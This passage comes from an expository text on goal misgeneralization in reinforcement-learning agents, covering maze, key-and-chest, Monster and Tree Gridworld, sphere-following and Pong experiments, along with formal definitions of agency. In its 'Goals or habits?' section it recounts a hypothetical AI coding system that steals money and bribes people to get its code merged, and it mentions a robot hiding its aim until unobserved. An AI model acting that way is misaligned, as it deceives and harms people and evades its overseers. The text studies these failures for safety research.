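The mazes are 8 by 8 squares, and each square is 16 pixels wide in the image the agent receives. The goal is a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, a diamond, a plus sign or a ring, which makes 12 possible objects. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these 12 agents for another 3 million steps, each on one of eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They trained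 another 190 agents with a *distractor* in the maze, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

For the tests, Brown and Young added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

Nothing in training required the agents' choices to be consistent, so Brown and Young first checked whether they were. They gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo method for rating chess players. The difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent should choose one over the other. For example, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C about 88% of the time.

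They calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which option it chose more often in each remaining pair. Ignoring near ties, 89.73% of these predictions were right. This is good evidence that the agents' preferences are mostly consistent, but predicting an agent's choices from its training is harder than predicting them from its other choices.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the preferred cue depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

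The two-stage agents kept their preferences from the first stage. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still went for blue objects and diamonds, and had also come to value crosses. Agents trained on more features also pursued more of the test objects.

Old preferences could also block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red became stronger. The training curves suggest that an agent that already goes to red things collects red crosses from the start, and so has little reason to learn about crosses. Agents often did worse for a while after the goal changed, but some whose new goal shared a feature with the old one did not. Blocking in animals follows the same pattern.

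The order of the two stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature. Crosses often ended up with much less value if they came second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### A model with ten numbers

To predict these preferences from an agent's training, Brown and Young simulate the training with a much simpler model. Their agents' networks have 4.8 million adjustable numbers, while the model has ten, one for each colour and shape. They call the method *latent policy gradients*. "Latent" means that the ten numbers are hypothetical quantities behind the behaviour and are not read directly from the network.

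The model calculates an object's value by adding the value of its colour to the value of its shape. The formula is v = φ · Sw, where φ (phi) is a list of ten entries, with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere, and w is the list of ten latent numbers. S is a table that controls how quickly the agent learns each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others.

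When objects a and b are both in the maze, the probability that the agent goes to a is

P(a) = e^v(a) / (1 + e^v(a) + e^v(b)).

The 1 represents reaching neither object. With only the goal present, the formula becomes e^v / (1 + e^v).

Simulated training changes w to make the agent more likely to reach the goal. A second term, weighted by τ (tau), favours some randomness, which keeps the probability below 100%. The two effects balance when the goal's value is 1/τ. Brown and Young's data gave τ = 0.698, so this value is about 1.43, at which the modelled agent reaches a lone goal 81% of the time.

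If the goal's value is v before training, the latent numbers after training are

w(new) = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

The difference 1/τ − v is the shortfall that training has to make up. Sᵀφ is the direction in which w moves, and dividing by its squared length makes the move exactly large enough to close that gap. The many settings of w that give the goal the target value form a flat surface in ten dimensions. The formula moves w to the nearest point on that surface, an operation called a *projection*. In a second stage, w starts where the first stage left it and moves only as far as the new goal requires, so old preferences can persist.

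Suppose an agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross, with all values starting at 0 for simplicity. With Brown and Young's fitted table, training on the red diamond assigns 56% of the 1.43 shortfall to red and 44% to the diamond shape, so red rises to 0.80 and diamond to 0.63. The value of a cross also falls to −0.20, because S contains a small negative link between the two shapes.

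A red cross is now worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which leaves a shortfall of 0.83 for the second stage. Training on a red cross assigns 33% of the shortfall to red and 67% to the cross shape, so red rises by 0.27 to 1.07 and the cross shape rises by 0.56 to 0.36. For an agent trained only on the red cross, the shortfall would have been 1.43, and the cross shape would have reached 0.97.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
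|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

This reproduces the main effects Brown and Young observed. The value of the diamond hardly falls in the second stage, the cross gains less because red already has value, and reversing the stages more than doubles the final value of the cross.

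The values also predict which object the agent will choose when it meets a blue cross and a red ring. Including the small effects of training on blue and ring, the model predicts that an agent trained only on the red cross will choose the blue cross 63% of the times it reaches either object, compared with 35% for an agent trained on the red diamond first. The fitted model, which starts training with slightly negative latent numbers instead of 0, predicts 87% and 35%, so the preference still reverses.

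### Colour in 2022 and shape in 2026

Agents favoured colour over shape in the test with the gem, but usually favoured shape in Brown and Young's mazes. The size of the objects may explain part of the difference. A line that covers two pixels has hardly any shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents always saw objects in squares 16 pixels wide. Size can't explain all of it, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also preferred the gem to the red line when both shapes were clearly visible.

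The choice of colours probably matters more. Changing a yellow line to red removes it from one of its two colour channels, and an agent that relied on that channel may no longer detect the line. Brown and Young didn't use yellow or any other mixture of two channels, so their tests could not produce this effect.

The 2022 test also used only one pair of objects, while the advantage for shape in 2026 is an average over many. In Brown and Young's fitted model, feature strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Colour can therefore win even in their mazes if the goal is a red or blue diamond. They didn't test a diagonal line, so its strength on this scale is unknown.

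The agents and their training also differed. Langosco and colleagues used a residual network, which has shortcut connections between its layers, and trained it for 200 million steps in mazes with textured backgrounds. Brown and Young used a simpler network with three convolutional layers and trained it for 3 million steps per stage. None of these studies varied these factors one at a time, so they can't show how much each contributed.

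Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, citing Ritter and colleagues. The main network in that study matched pictures of unfamiliar objects to objects of the same shape, rather than the same colour, in 68% of cases with one set of pictures and 97% with another. But this network had already learned to name objects in photographs, a task in which shape is often more useful than colour. Its preference for shape may have come from the photographs as much as from the type of network.

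When colour and shape are equally reliable during training, image classifiers have tended to rely on colour. Scimeca and colleagues found this in their experiments, and *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that a convolutional network trained on such pictures kept nearly perfect information about colour but much less about shape. In some layers, it kept even less information about shape than an untrained network did. With photographs, Geirhos and colleagues report that standard networks often rely on surface texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape.

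So there is no general rule that convolutional networks prefer shape, and Brown and Young's result is something of an exception among the studies with equally reliable cues. Their result may depend on how they drew the objects, since their crosses and diamonds had such different effects. A useful next experiment would be to put the yellow line and the gem into their mazes, with both networks.

### Predicting the winner before the test

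Brown and Young's model used an agent's training history to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. It was right for 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near ties, and for 79.03% when they considered only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. The second figure probably includes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, so the observed preference in those pairs rests on few episodes.

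These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but they also tested it on training histories it had not been fitted to. They measured its error by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly:

| Test | Error of the model | Error of guessing equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All agents used for fitting | 0.151 | 0.368 |
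| A quarter of training histories held out | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | 0.185 | 0.378 |

The error hardly rises for held-out histories, so the model hasn't just memorised its data. The last row is more impressive, because the model had never used data from an agent with two goals. The error could still be lower, since scores fitted separately to each agent's observed choices have an error of 0.092.

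A simpler version of the model that ignored the first stage got the direction right in only 77.28% of pairs. Another that treated both stages as happening at once got 87.10%, almost as good as the full model. The order of the stages can matter a great deal for a particular pair of goals, as it did for the crosses, but it explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

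Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is a bigger problem in light of the experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Brown and Young argue that the many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages, such as the general advantage of shape, because accidents in individual agents should partly cancel out. It is less convincing for the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond, which compares one agent of each kind. The 96 two-stage agents without distractors are also copies of 12 first-stage agents, so an accident in one could affect eight others.

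The experiments are also limited to one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages. The model assumes that the values of colour and shape add up, which would fail for an agent that pursued red crosses but not other red things or other crosses.

Above all, the model needs a lot of data about trained agents. Brown and Young fitted its table to about 82,000 combinations of an agent and a pair of objects, including pairs with the new colour and shapes. With those data, they could predict the effect of new training sequences in the same game. The strawberry robot's engineers couldn't use the table to predict whether it will follow a bucket's gleam or its outline, because the table has no entry for either. They would have to train several robots with different random seeds and watch where each one throws when the gleam and the outline are in different places.

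## Keys and shields: when a means replaces the end, and what counts as a goal

In the games so far, the stand-in cue was a feature of the target, such as its colour, or a place or direction where the target usually was. A cue can also be a step on the way to the target. An agent that has to do one thing to earn a reward for another may keep doing the first after it has stopped being useful.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a maze game with keys and chests, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes contain twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes contain twice as many keys as chests.

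With made-up numbers, the difference looks like this:

| | Training maze | Test maze |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 4 | 8 |
| Chests | 8 | 4 |
| Most chests the agent can open | 4 | 4 |
| Keys that can't open anything | 0 | 4 |

In the training maze, every key can open a chest, and chests are so common that the agent often comes across one on its way to the next key. An agent that collects every key and opens the chests it happens to pass does very well. In the test maze, half the keys are useless and the agent has to look for the chests.

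The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game shows the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys while some chests were still unopened.

In CoinRun, the agent earned the same rewards in training whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. In the key game, by contrast, the agent got no reward for picking up keys, but it collected every one because each key had brought it closer to a reward in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent makes progress towards it more often than towards opening chests. They also cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy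 for it.

Collecting extra keys on its own reduces the agent's return only slightly. With the same small penalty for delay as in the cheese maze, a 50-step detour for useless keys lowers the last chest's value by about 5%. Chasing the displayed keys reduces the return more, since the agent may never open the remaining chests. The average return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but that gap is hard to interpret unless the agent can open the same number of chests in both.

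It is also unclear what the agent had learned. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an informal account of the same experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". In a comment on that post, adamShimi suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent does open all the chests when the displayed keys don't distract it. If it does, it still pursues the intended goal, but in a wasteful order. The published descriptions fit both readings. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. That comparison would help settle which reading is right.

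### Shields after the last monster

In the key game, the researchers changed the mazes between training and testing. Shah and colleagues built a game, Monster Gridworld, in which the agent's own actions cause the change.

The game starts on a 14 by 14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple. Monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 whenever one catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The monsters have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't outrun them for long. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

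Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length and at least 3 billion steps per agent. They discarded the best and worst seeds for each length and tested the remaining agents on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moves at random.

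Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, because an agent has to find five shields and meet five monsters to destroy them all, and it seldom has time for that in a short training episode. An agent that always prefers shields to apples therefore earns about as much reward in training as one that prefers them only while there are monsters. In a 200-step episode, a trained agent often destroys all the monsters and then has to act in a situation it has hardly ever seen.

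The agent reached this situation by surviving and fighting well, without any change to the game. An agent that never learned to use shields would still have had five monsters chasing it at step 200. Practice narrowed the range of situations the agent saw in the coloured-signal maze of Suau and colleagues, whereas in Monster Gridworld the agent's skill leads it into new situations once the episode is long enough. Testing the agent in more 25-step episodes would hardly ever reveal the problem, no matter how many were run.

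The agents trained on short episodes still pursued apples to some extent. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters, and place these agents somewhere in the middle. They point out that training contained the information needed to learn the right policy, since the agents received a reward for every apple and never for a shield. As with the keys, the wrong policy worked well enough that training put little pressure on the agents to use this information.

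### Chopping down the last tree

Another game by Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld, has no separate test. The agent lives on a grid of 10 by 10 squares that starts with ten trees, and it earns 1 for each tree it chops down. The game never restarts, and the agent learns as it goes along. New trees grow more slowly when fewer are left. With n trees standing, the chance of a new one is 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11), but never less than one in a million:

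| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | about 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | about 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | about 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 million steps |

Trees grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and regrowth practically stops once the last one is gone. The best policy is to chop fewer trees when they are scarce.

At first the agent moves at random and seldom hits a tree, so the forest stays full. As it gets better at chopping, it earns more reward, because the trees still grow back faster than it can cut them. Around the time its reward peaks, it has become good enough to clear the whole forest, and it does so in most of the 256 copies of the game running in parallel. It then earns almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to chop when seven or more trees are standing and to leave them alone otherwise. In other runs,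 trees cannot grow on an empty grid, so the forest never comes back.

Shah and colleagues count the agent at its peak as a case of goal misgeneralization. All its experience up to then was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", and it behaved enough like the second to wipe out the forest. But the agent may not have known how the forest works. An agent that cared only about its long-run reward, but had never seen an empty grid, might also have cut down the last tree.

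Whichever description is right, this game shows that competence can make things worse. An agent that moves at random leaves the forest standing and keeps getting a tree now and then, while the skilled agent destroys its only source of reward.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both define goal misgeneralization in ways meant to specify when such behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. The first definition relies on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain the same system either mechanically or as something that acts on beliefs and desires, and that they use whichever explanation works better.

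Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by what it tries to maximise. This use of "agent" is narrower than the usual one in reinforcement learning. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, turn on the heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

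To decide between the two, they calculate how probable the system's path would be under each kind of description:

P(path | agent) = Σ w(R) × P(path | R)

P(path | device) = Σ w(d) × P(path | d)

The first sum covers all the reward functions R that the system might be maximising, and the second covers all the devices d that it might be. The weights w express how plausible each one is in advance, and they add up to 1 in each sum. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

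P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

An agent doesn't have to act perfectly. The model assumes that an agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and it averages over all values of ε (epsilon) from 0 to 1. In one example, a system took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and it was still classified as an agent.

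Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new situation is low and P(path | agent) is greater than P(path | device), on average over the paths it takes there. They tried this out on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They didn't train any agents for this purpose, and instead wrote rules that produce four kinds of path. The numbers in the middle columns are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation:

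| Path | Explained as an agent | Explained as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest route to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal in its usual place, random steps until the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

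The second row shows the mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The gap of 15.9 means its path is about eight million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. Only the reward distinguishes its policy from the successful one in the last row. The third row shows a capability failure. Neither description fits random steps well, so the device description fits only slightly better.

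The result for the second row depends on what information the devices had. In this calculation, a device's only inputs are the kind of square in front of it and its last move. Such a device can follow a wall, and Orseau and colleagues show that their method correctly classifies this behavior as the work of a device. But it can't head for a distant square. The agent model has its position on the grid as an input, so almost any efficient walk to a faraway place will look like the work of an agent. A neural network receives the whole maze at once and could in principle have learned an enormous set of reactions that produce the same walk. The comparison didn't include devices of that kind.

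Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. If we give longer descriptions less weight in advance, we end up favoring the description of the network as an agent, even though the network only reacts.

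This reply is limited because, if any computer program may count as a device, one such device is a program that contains a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description only by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a different weighting, which also penalises programs for their running time. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power, and call their definition of agency relative.

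### Agents with more than one goal

The collector of keys and chests is harder to classify than the mouse that goes to a corner, because it goes to several kinds of object. Orseau and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system heads for a magenta balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to a green one. The device description scores 64.5, where lower is better. The agent description scores 92.1 if the agent has to keep the same goal throughout, but 30.3 if it may occasionally switch. The system is therefore classified as an agent only if its goal is allowed to change.

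In their version of the definition, Langosco and colleagues didn't allow goals to switch, and each of their reward functions rewards reaching a single place. If this version were applied to the key game, a system that walks to one key, then to another, and then to a chest might well be classified as a device. If the list of reward functions also included "1 for each key", the system would probably be classified as an agent. With "1 for each key and 1 for each chest" on the list, the agent description might fit better still. Someone therefore has to decide which goals the system might have before using the definition to determine what it is pursuing.

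Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible weights for possible goals is generally hard, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments. They add that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit naturally into either category.

### What the agent could easily learn to do

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using two terms. A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs little extra training, compared with learning the task from scratch, to do it well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well there without extra training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire anything.

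The two definitions agree on the clearest cases and differ on several others:

| Case | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goes efficiently to the wrong place and could quickly learn to go to the right one | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Goes efficiently to the wrong place and could not quickly learn to go to the right one | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |
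| Moves at random | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| Image classifier that detects snow in place of wolves | Not covered | Goal misgeneralization |
| Achieves the intended goal after a needless detour | Depends on what counts as low reward | Depends on what counts as doing the task well |

The second row matters for the agents in this section. The agent trained on 25-step episodes already eats some apples, so it could presumably learn quickly to eat more after the monsters have gone. It seems to meet the extra condition, although the published results don't include a test of how quickly it would learn.

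It is harder to say which goal the agent's behaviour is consistent with. Shah and colleagues name "collect apples and shields", and they want their examples to include a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the maximum. For an agent in the middle of a spectrum, one can look for such a task by adjusting how many points a shield is worth. But a goal with numbers chosen to fit the behaviour explains less than one stated in advance. Estimating a shield's value from some episodes and using it to predict what the agent does in others would be more convincing, as Brown and Young did with colours and shapes.

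The last row shows the problem raised by adamShimi's reading of the key game. If the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests, its behaviour is arguably consistent with the intended goal. Its return is somewhat lower than it could be, but neither definition specifies how large a drop it requires.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this criticism directly in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They call the definition by Langosco and colleagues "semi-formal" because it makes goal-directedness precise but leaves "low reward" undefined. They also note that Shah and colleagues show how a random policy performs in Monster Gridworld but don't formally set a standard for comparison.

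Marklund and colleagues propose two standards, which are meant for judging catastrophes but could also be applied here. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent at all. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

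In the paper's grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves a value of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

By this standard, the key collector does no damage. Without an agent, nobody opens any chests, so the baseline is 0 and an agent that opens three out of four is an improvement. Its regret is a quarter of what it could have earned. Even the agent that cleared the forest never scores below 0, because the reward counts only felled trees. If the designers also wanted a forest, they should have included it in the reward, and part of the fault would be reward misspecification.

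### Goals or habits?

Some researchers think that an agent that behaves competently towards the wrong end is pursuing a goal. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Jacob Hilton, who had studied the internals of a CoinRun agent, wrote that there was "no doubt" that the agent "is best described as trying to get to the end of the level". Rohin Shah commented that CoinRun was a particularly clear example of robust capabilities combined with an objective that isn't robust.

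Shah and colleagues also have a practical reason for using the word "goal". An agent that keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal may do more harm than one that breaks down. They illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that writes software. Its designers reward it for code that people accept, and it learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. At first, the best way to do that is to write good code. As it learns more, it finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the details of the story "quite implausible", but know of no concrete technical reason to rule out a catastrophe of this sort.

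A sceptic can answer that the game-playing agents have only habits, the word Suau and colleagues use for their own agents. Geirhos and colleagues' caution about crediting machines with high-level abilities supports a similar view. Neither group was writing about the key game, but both positions suggest describing it modestly, by saying that the sight of a key makes the agent approach. The agent's reaching for the keys in the corner of the screen seems to support this description, because something that wanted more keys would gain nothing by reaching for those it already had.

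This evidence is weaker than it looks. Keys are scarce in training and chests are common, so the agent probably used most keys soon after finding them and rarely saw many in the corner. An agent that did have the goal of collecting keys might mistake an unfamiliar full row of them for keys it could still pick up, just as a person who wants to catch a train may run to the wrong platform.

The agent's behaviour in mazes is evidence against the simplest version of the habit view, that the agent just moves towards any key it sees. Such an agent would get stuck behind the first wall, but the trained agent finds its way round, so it must have learned something about routes. This doesn't show that it compares plans, because a large set of learned reactions could also produce good routes in mazes similar to those in training.

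On that point the sceptics and the researchers who ran the experiments largely agree. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as a trained system itself being an optimiser. They treat it as distinct from goal misgeneralization, since either can occur without the other. Shah and colleagues regard mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, but they don't assume that their agents search through plans either.

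Their answer to the sceptic is that there is a risk whenever an agent's skills carry over to new situations and the intended goal doesn't, whether or not the agent runs an inner search. This is a good answer when the agent already has the skills to do damage. The agent in Tree Gridworld can destroy a forest whether it chops by plan or by habit.

The answer works less well for the software writer that turns to bribery. Its training never included stealing money to buy clicks, so it has to recognise an unfamiliar action as a new means to its end. None of the agents with keys, shields or trees did anything comparable; they kept using the means they had practised. A robot that hides its aim until nobody is watching would also have to recognise a new means in this way.

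Research on a different game suggests that the gap may be smaller than the sceptic assumes. FAR AI, a research organisation, replicated a network that Guez and colleagues trained in 2019 to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The network learned by reinforcement learning, without a model of the game to plan with. FAR AI calls it a mesa-optimizer and released it so that others could study how such systems work. It says the field previously lacked a clear-cut example. If FAR AI's description is right, ordinary training on rewards can produce something that plans. That wouldn't mean that the key collector plans, or that a planner trained on the key game would value keys for their own sake.

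An experiment could narrow the disagreement by giving the agent a new way to get keys, such as a lever that releases them. The agent would first learn what levers do in mazes with neither keys nor chests. If it then went to the lever when no keys were in sight, "it wants keys" would explain the behavior in a way that "it approaches keys" doesn't. If it also pulled the lever when every chest was already open, the keys would have become an end in themselves. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because an agent that ignored the lever might still have a goal but be unable to combine what it had learned.

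The experiments so far also provide little evidence about how often agents develop goals of this kind. Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and Langosco and colleagues did the same when they reversed the ratio of keys to chests. To measure the frequency more systematically, Shah and colleagues propose changing features that stay fixed during training, one at a time in tests, and counting how many changes lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

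## The guide and the paddle: when another player becomes the cue

Shah and colleagues designed some of their examples to go wrong, but one came from an agent that another DeepMind team had already built for a project on learning from others. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching another player and still remember it after that player had gone. In this case, the other player is the cue that the agent learns in place of the goal.

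The agent moves through a hilly 3D world with obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a particular order, and may go round this loop in either direction. It earns 1 for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. The first sphere always earns 1, and after a mistake the agent carries on as if the wrong sphere had been its first. Each task has a new order, which is hidden from the agent. With five spheres, there are 24 possible loops, counting each direction separately, and only two are right.

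A scripted bot programmed with the correct order also runs round the loop. The agent earns no reward for staying near the bot, but following it is the easiest way to visit the right spheres.

### How the agent learned to follow

During training, the bot disappears and reappears at random. An agent that can only follow the bot earns little reward while the bot is hidden. To do better, the agent has to remember the route, and its network has a memory for this purpose.

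The researchers also added a training signal, which they call an *attention loss*. The network has to predict the bot's position relative to the agent, and training reduces the error in this prediction. This makes the network keep track of the bot, but doesn't reward the agent for being close to it. Agents trained without this signal, without a memory, or without the bot didn't learn even part of the task.

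In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the bot and then to remember the route. Eventually it no longer needed the bot, because it had learned to try out different orders and keep the one that earned rewards. To keep the agent learning from the bot, the researchers made the tasks harder as it improved. They measured its dependence on the bot as

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E.

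Here E is the bot's own score, and the three A's are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. The measure is about 0 for an agent that finds the order by itself, ½ + ¼ = 0.75 for one that follows perfectly but remembers nothing, and about 1 for one that also remembers the route. For the final agent, the training procedure widened the range of tasks when the measure rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when the measure fell below 0.75. This kept the tasks at a difficulty where the bot was useful.

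The researchers ran 1,000 trials in which the bot showed the resulting agent one of the two correct directions. Every time the agent completed a correct loop, it copied the bot's direction, although the other direction earned the same reward.

### A guide that goes the wrong way

Bhoopchand and colleagues also show what happens when the bot is wrong. In one episode, the bot switched to an incorrect route halfway through, and the agent kept following it. In another, the bot showed an incorrect route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone.

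In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues replaced the disappearing bot with an "anti-expert" that stays and visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it and scored far below a random policy. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

With five spheres, following a bot that takes the wrong route can bring the score down to −13 after three laps. Suppose the correct loop is 1-2-3-4-5 and the bot goes 1-3-5-2-4. The follower earns 1 point for the first sphere and loses 1 for each of the next 14, which are all out of order. Three laps behind a correct guide would have earned 15.

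The agent needs skill to score that badly, because it has to get past the obstacles and reach one sphere after another. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which they give as a contrasting example of a capability failure.

The agent could have noticed that something was wrong, since its inputs include its most recent reward. But the training bots varied only in their speed and in how often they disappeared, and they always followed the right order. A penalty in training therefore probably meant that the agent had strayed from the route, and the best response was to return to the bot. Nothing in training taught the agent to treat a penalty as evidence that the bot was wrong.

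This persistence is useful when the guide is merely clumsy. The agent had never encountered a noisy guide in training, but it could still learn and remember the route when up to 30% of the bot's movement was random.

### A failure nobody planned

The agent's developers reported the problem among the limitations of their work and called it a case of "objective misgeneralisation". Their report is better evidence that such failures can arise in ordinary research than the purpose-built games provide. But it is a single case that someone happened to notice, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

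The training was designed to make the agent copy its guide, though the failure was unplanned. The attention loss, the helpful bot and the adjustment of difficulty all encouraged the agent to rely on the guide, while the reward did not depend on whether it did. I think the case mainly shows that a correct reward can fail to override other pressures in training. It is weaker evidence that an agent would come to depend on a guide without those pressures.

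It is also uncertain whether the agent could have done what its designers intended. It couldn't solve the task when there was no bot. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that it could learn to with little extra training, but they don't report testing this. Still, the agent could have done better without finding the right order, because standing still would have avoided most of the penalties.

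Bhoopchand and colleagues hypothesize that the agent would learn whom to copy if it trained with a wider range of partners, including clumsy ones and ones with different aims. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion, but they tested more varied training in CoinRun, not on this agent.

The repair seems promising because the agent would lose points in training for following a wrong guide, and those penalties would help it tell good guides from bad. However, the agent would also need another way to find the order. In worlds too hard to explore alone, it might learn only to leave a bad guide, which would raise its score to about 0 without solving the task.

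### The paddle that follows the ball

In the Atari game Pong, the other player is an opponent. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose decisions people can read. The agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, and calculate relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns to use these relations to choose actions. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

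In the researchers' Pong example, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of that paddle and the ball was 0.996. They suggest that the agent preferred the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, but they didn't test this.

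Most Pong agents work from the screen image and have no tree to read. Researchers often examine them with importance maps, like the saliency map that revealed the bubbles in the insect photographs. The maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play, but such maps don't show how a network uses what they highlight.

Delfosse and colleagues therefore changed the game. In one version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the agents with readable decisions and the ones that work from images dropped to the level of random play.

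### Pong with a lazy opponent

In another version, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The opponent's position then no longer shows where the ball is as it approaches the agent. This shouldn't make the game harder for a player who watches the ball.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari* how they made this version. The game's source code isn't public, so they overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, their program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height where it hit the ball.

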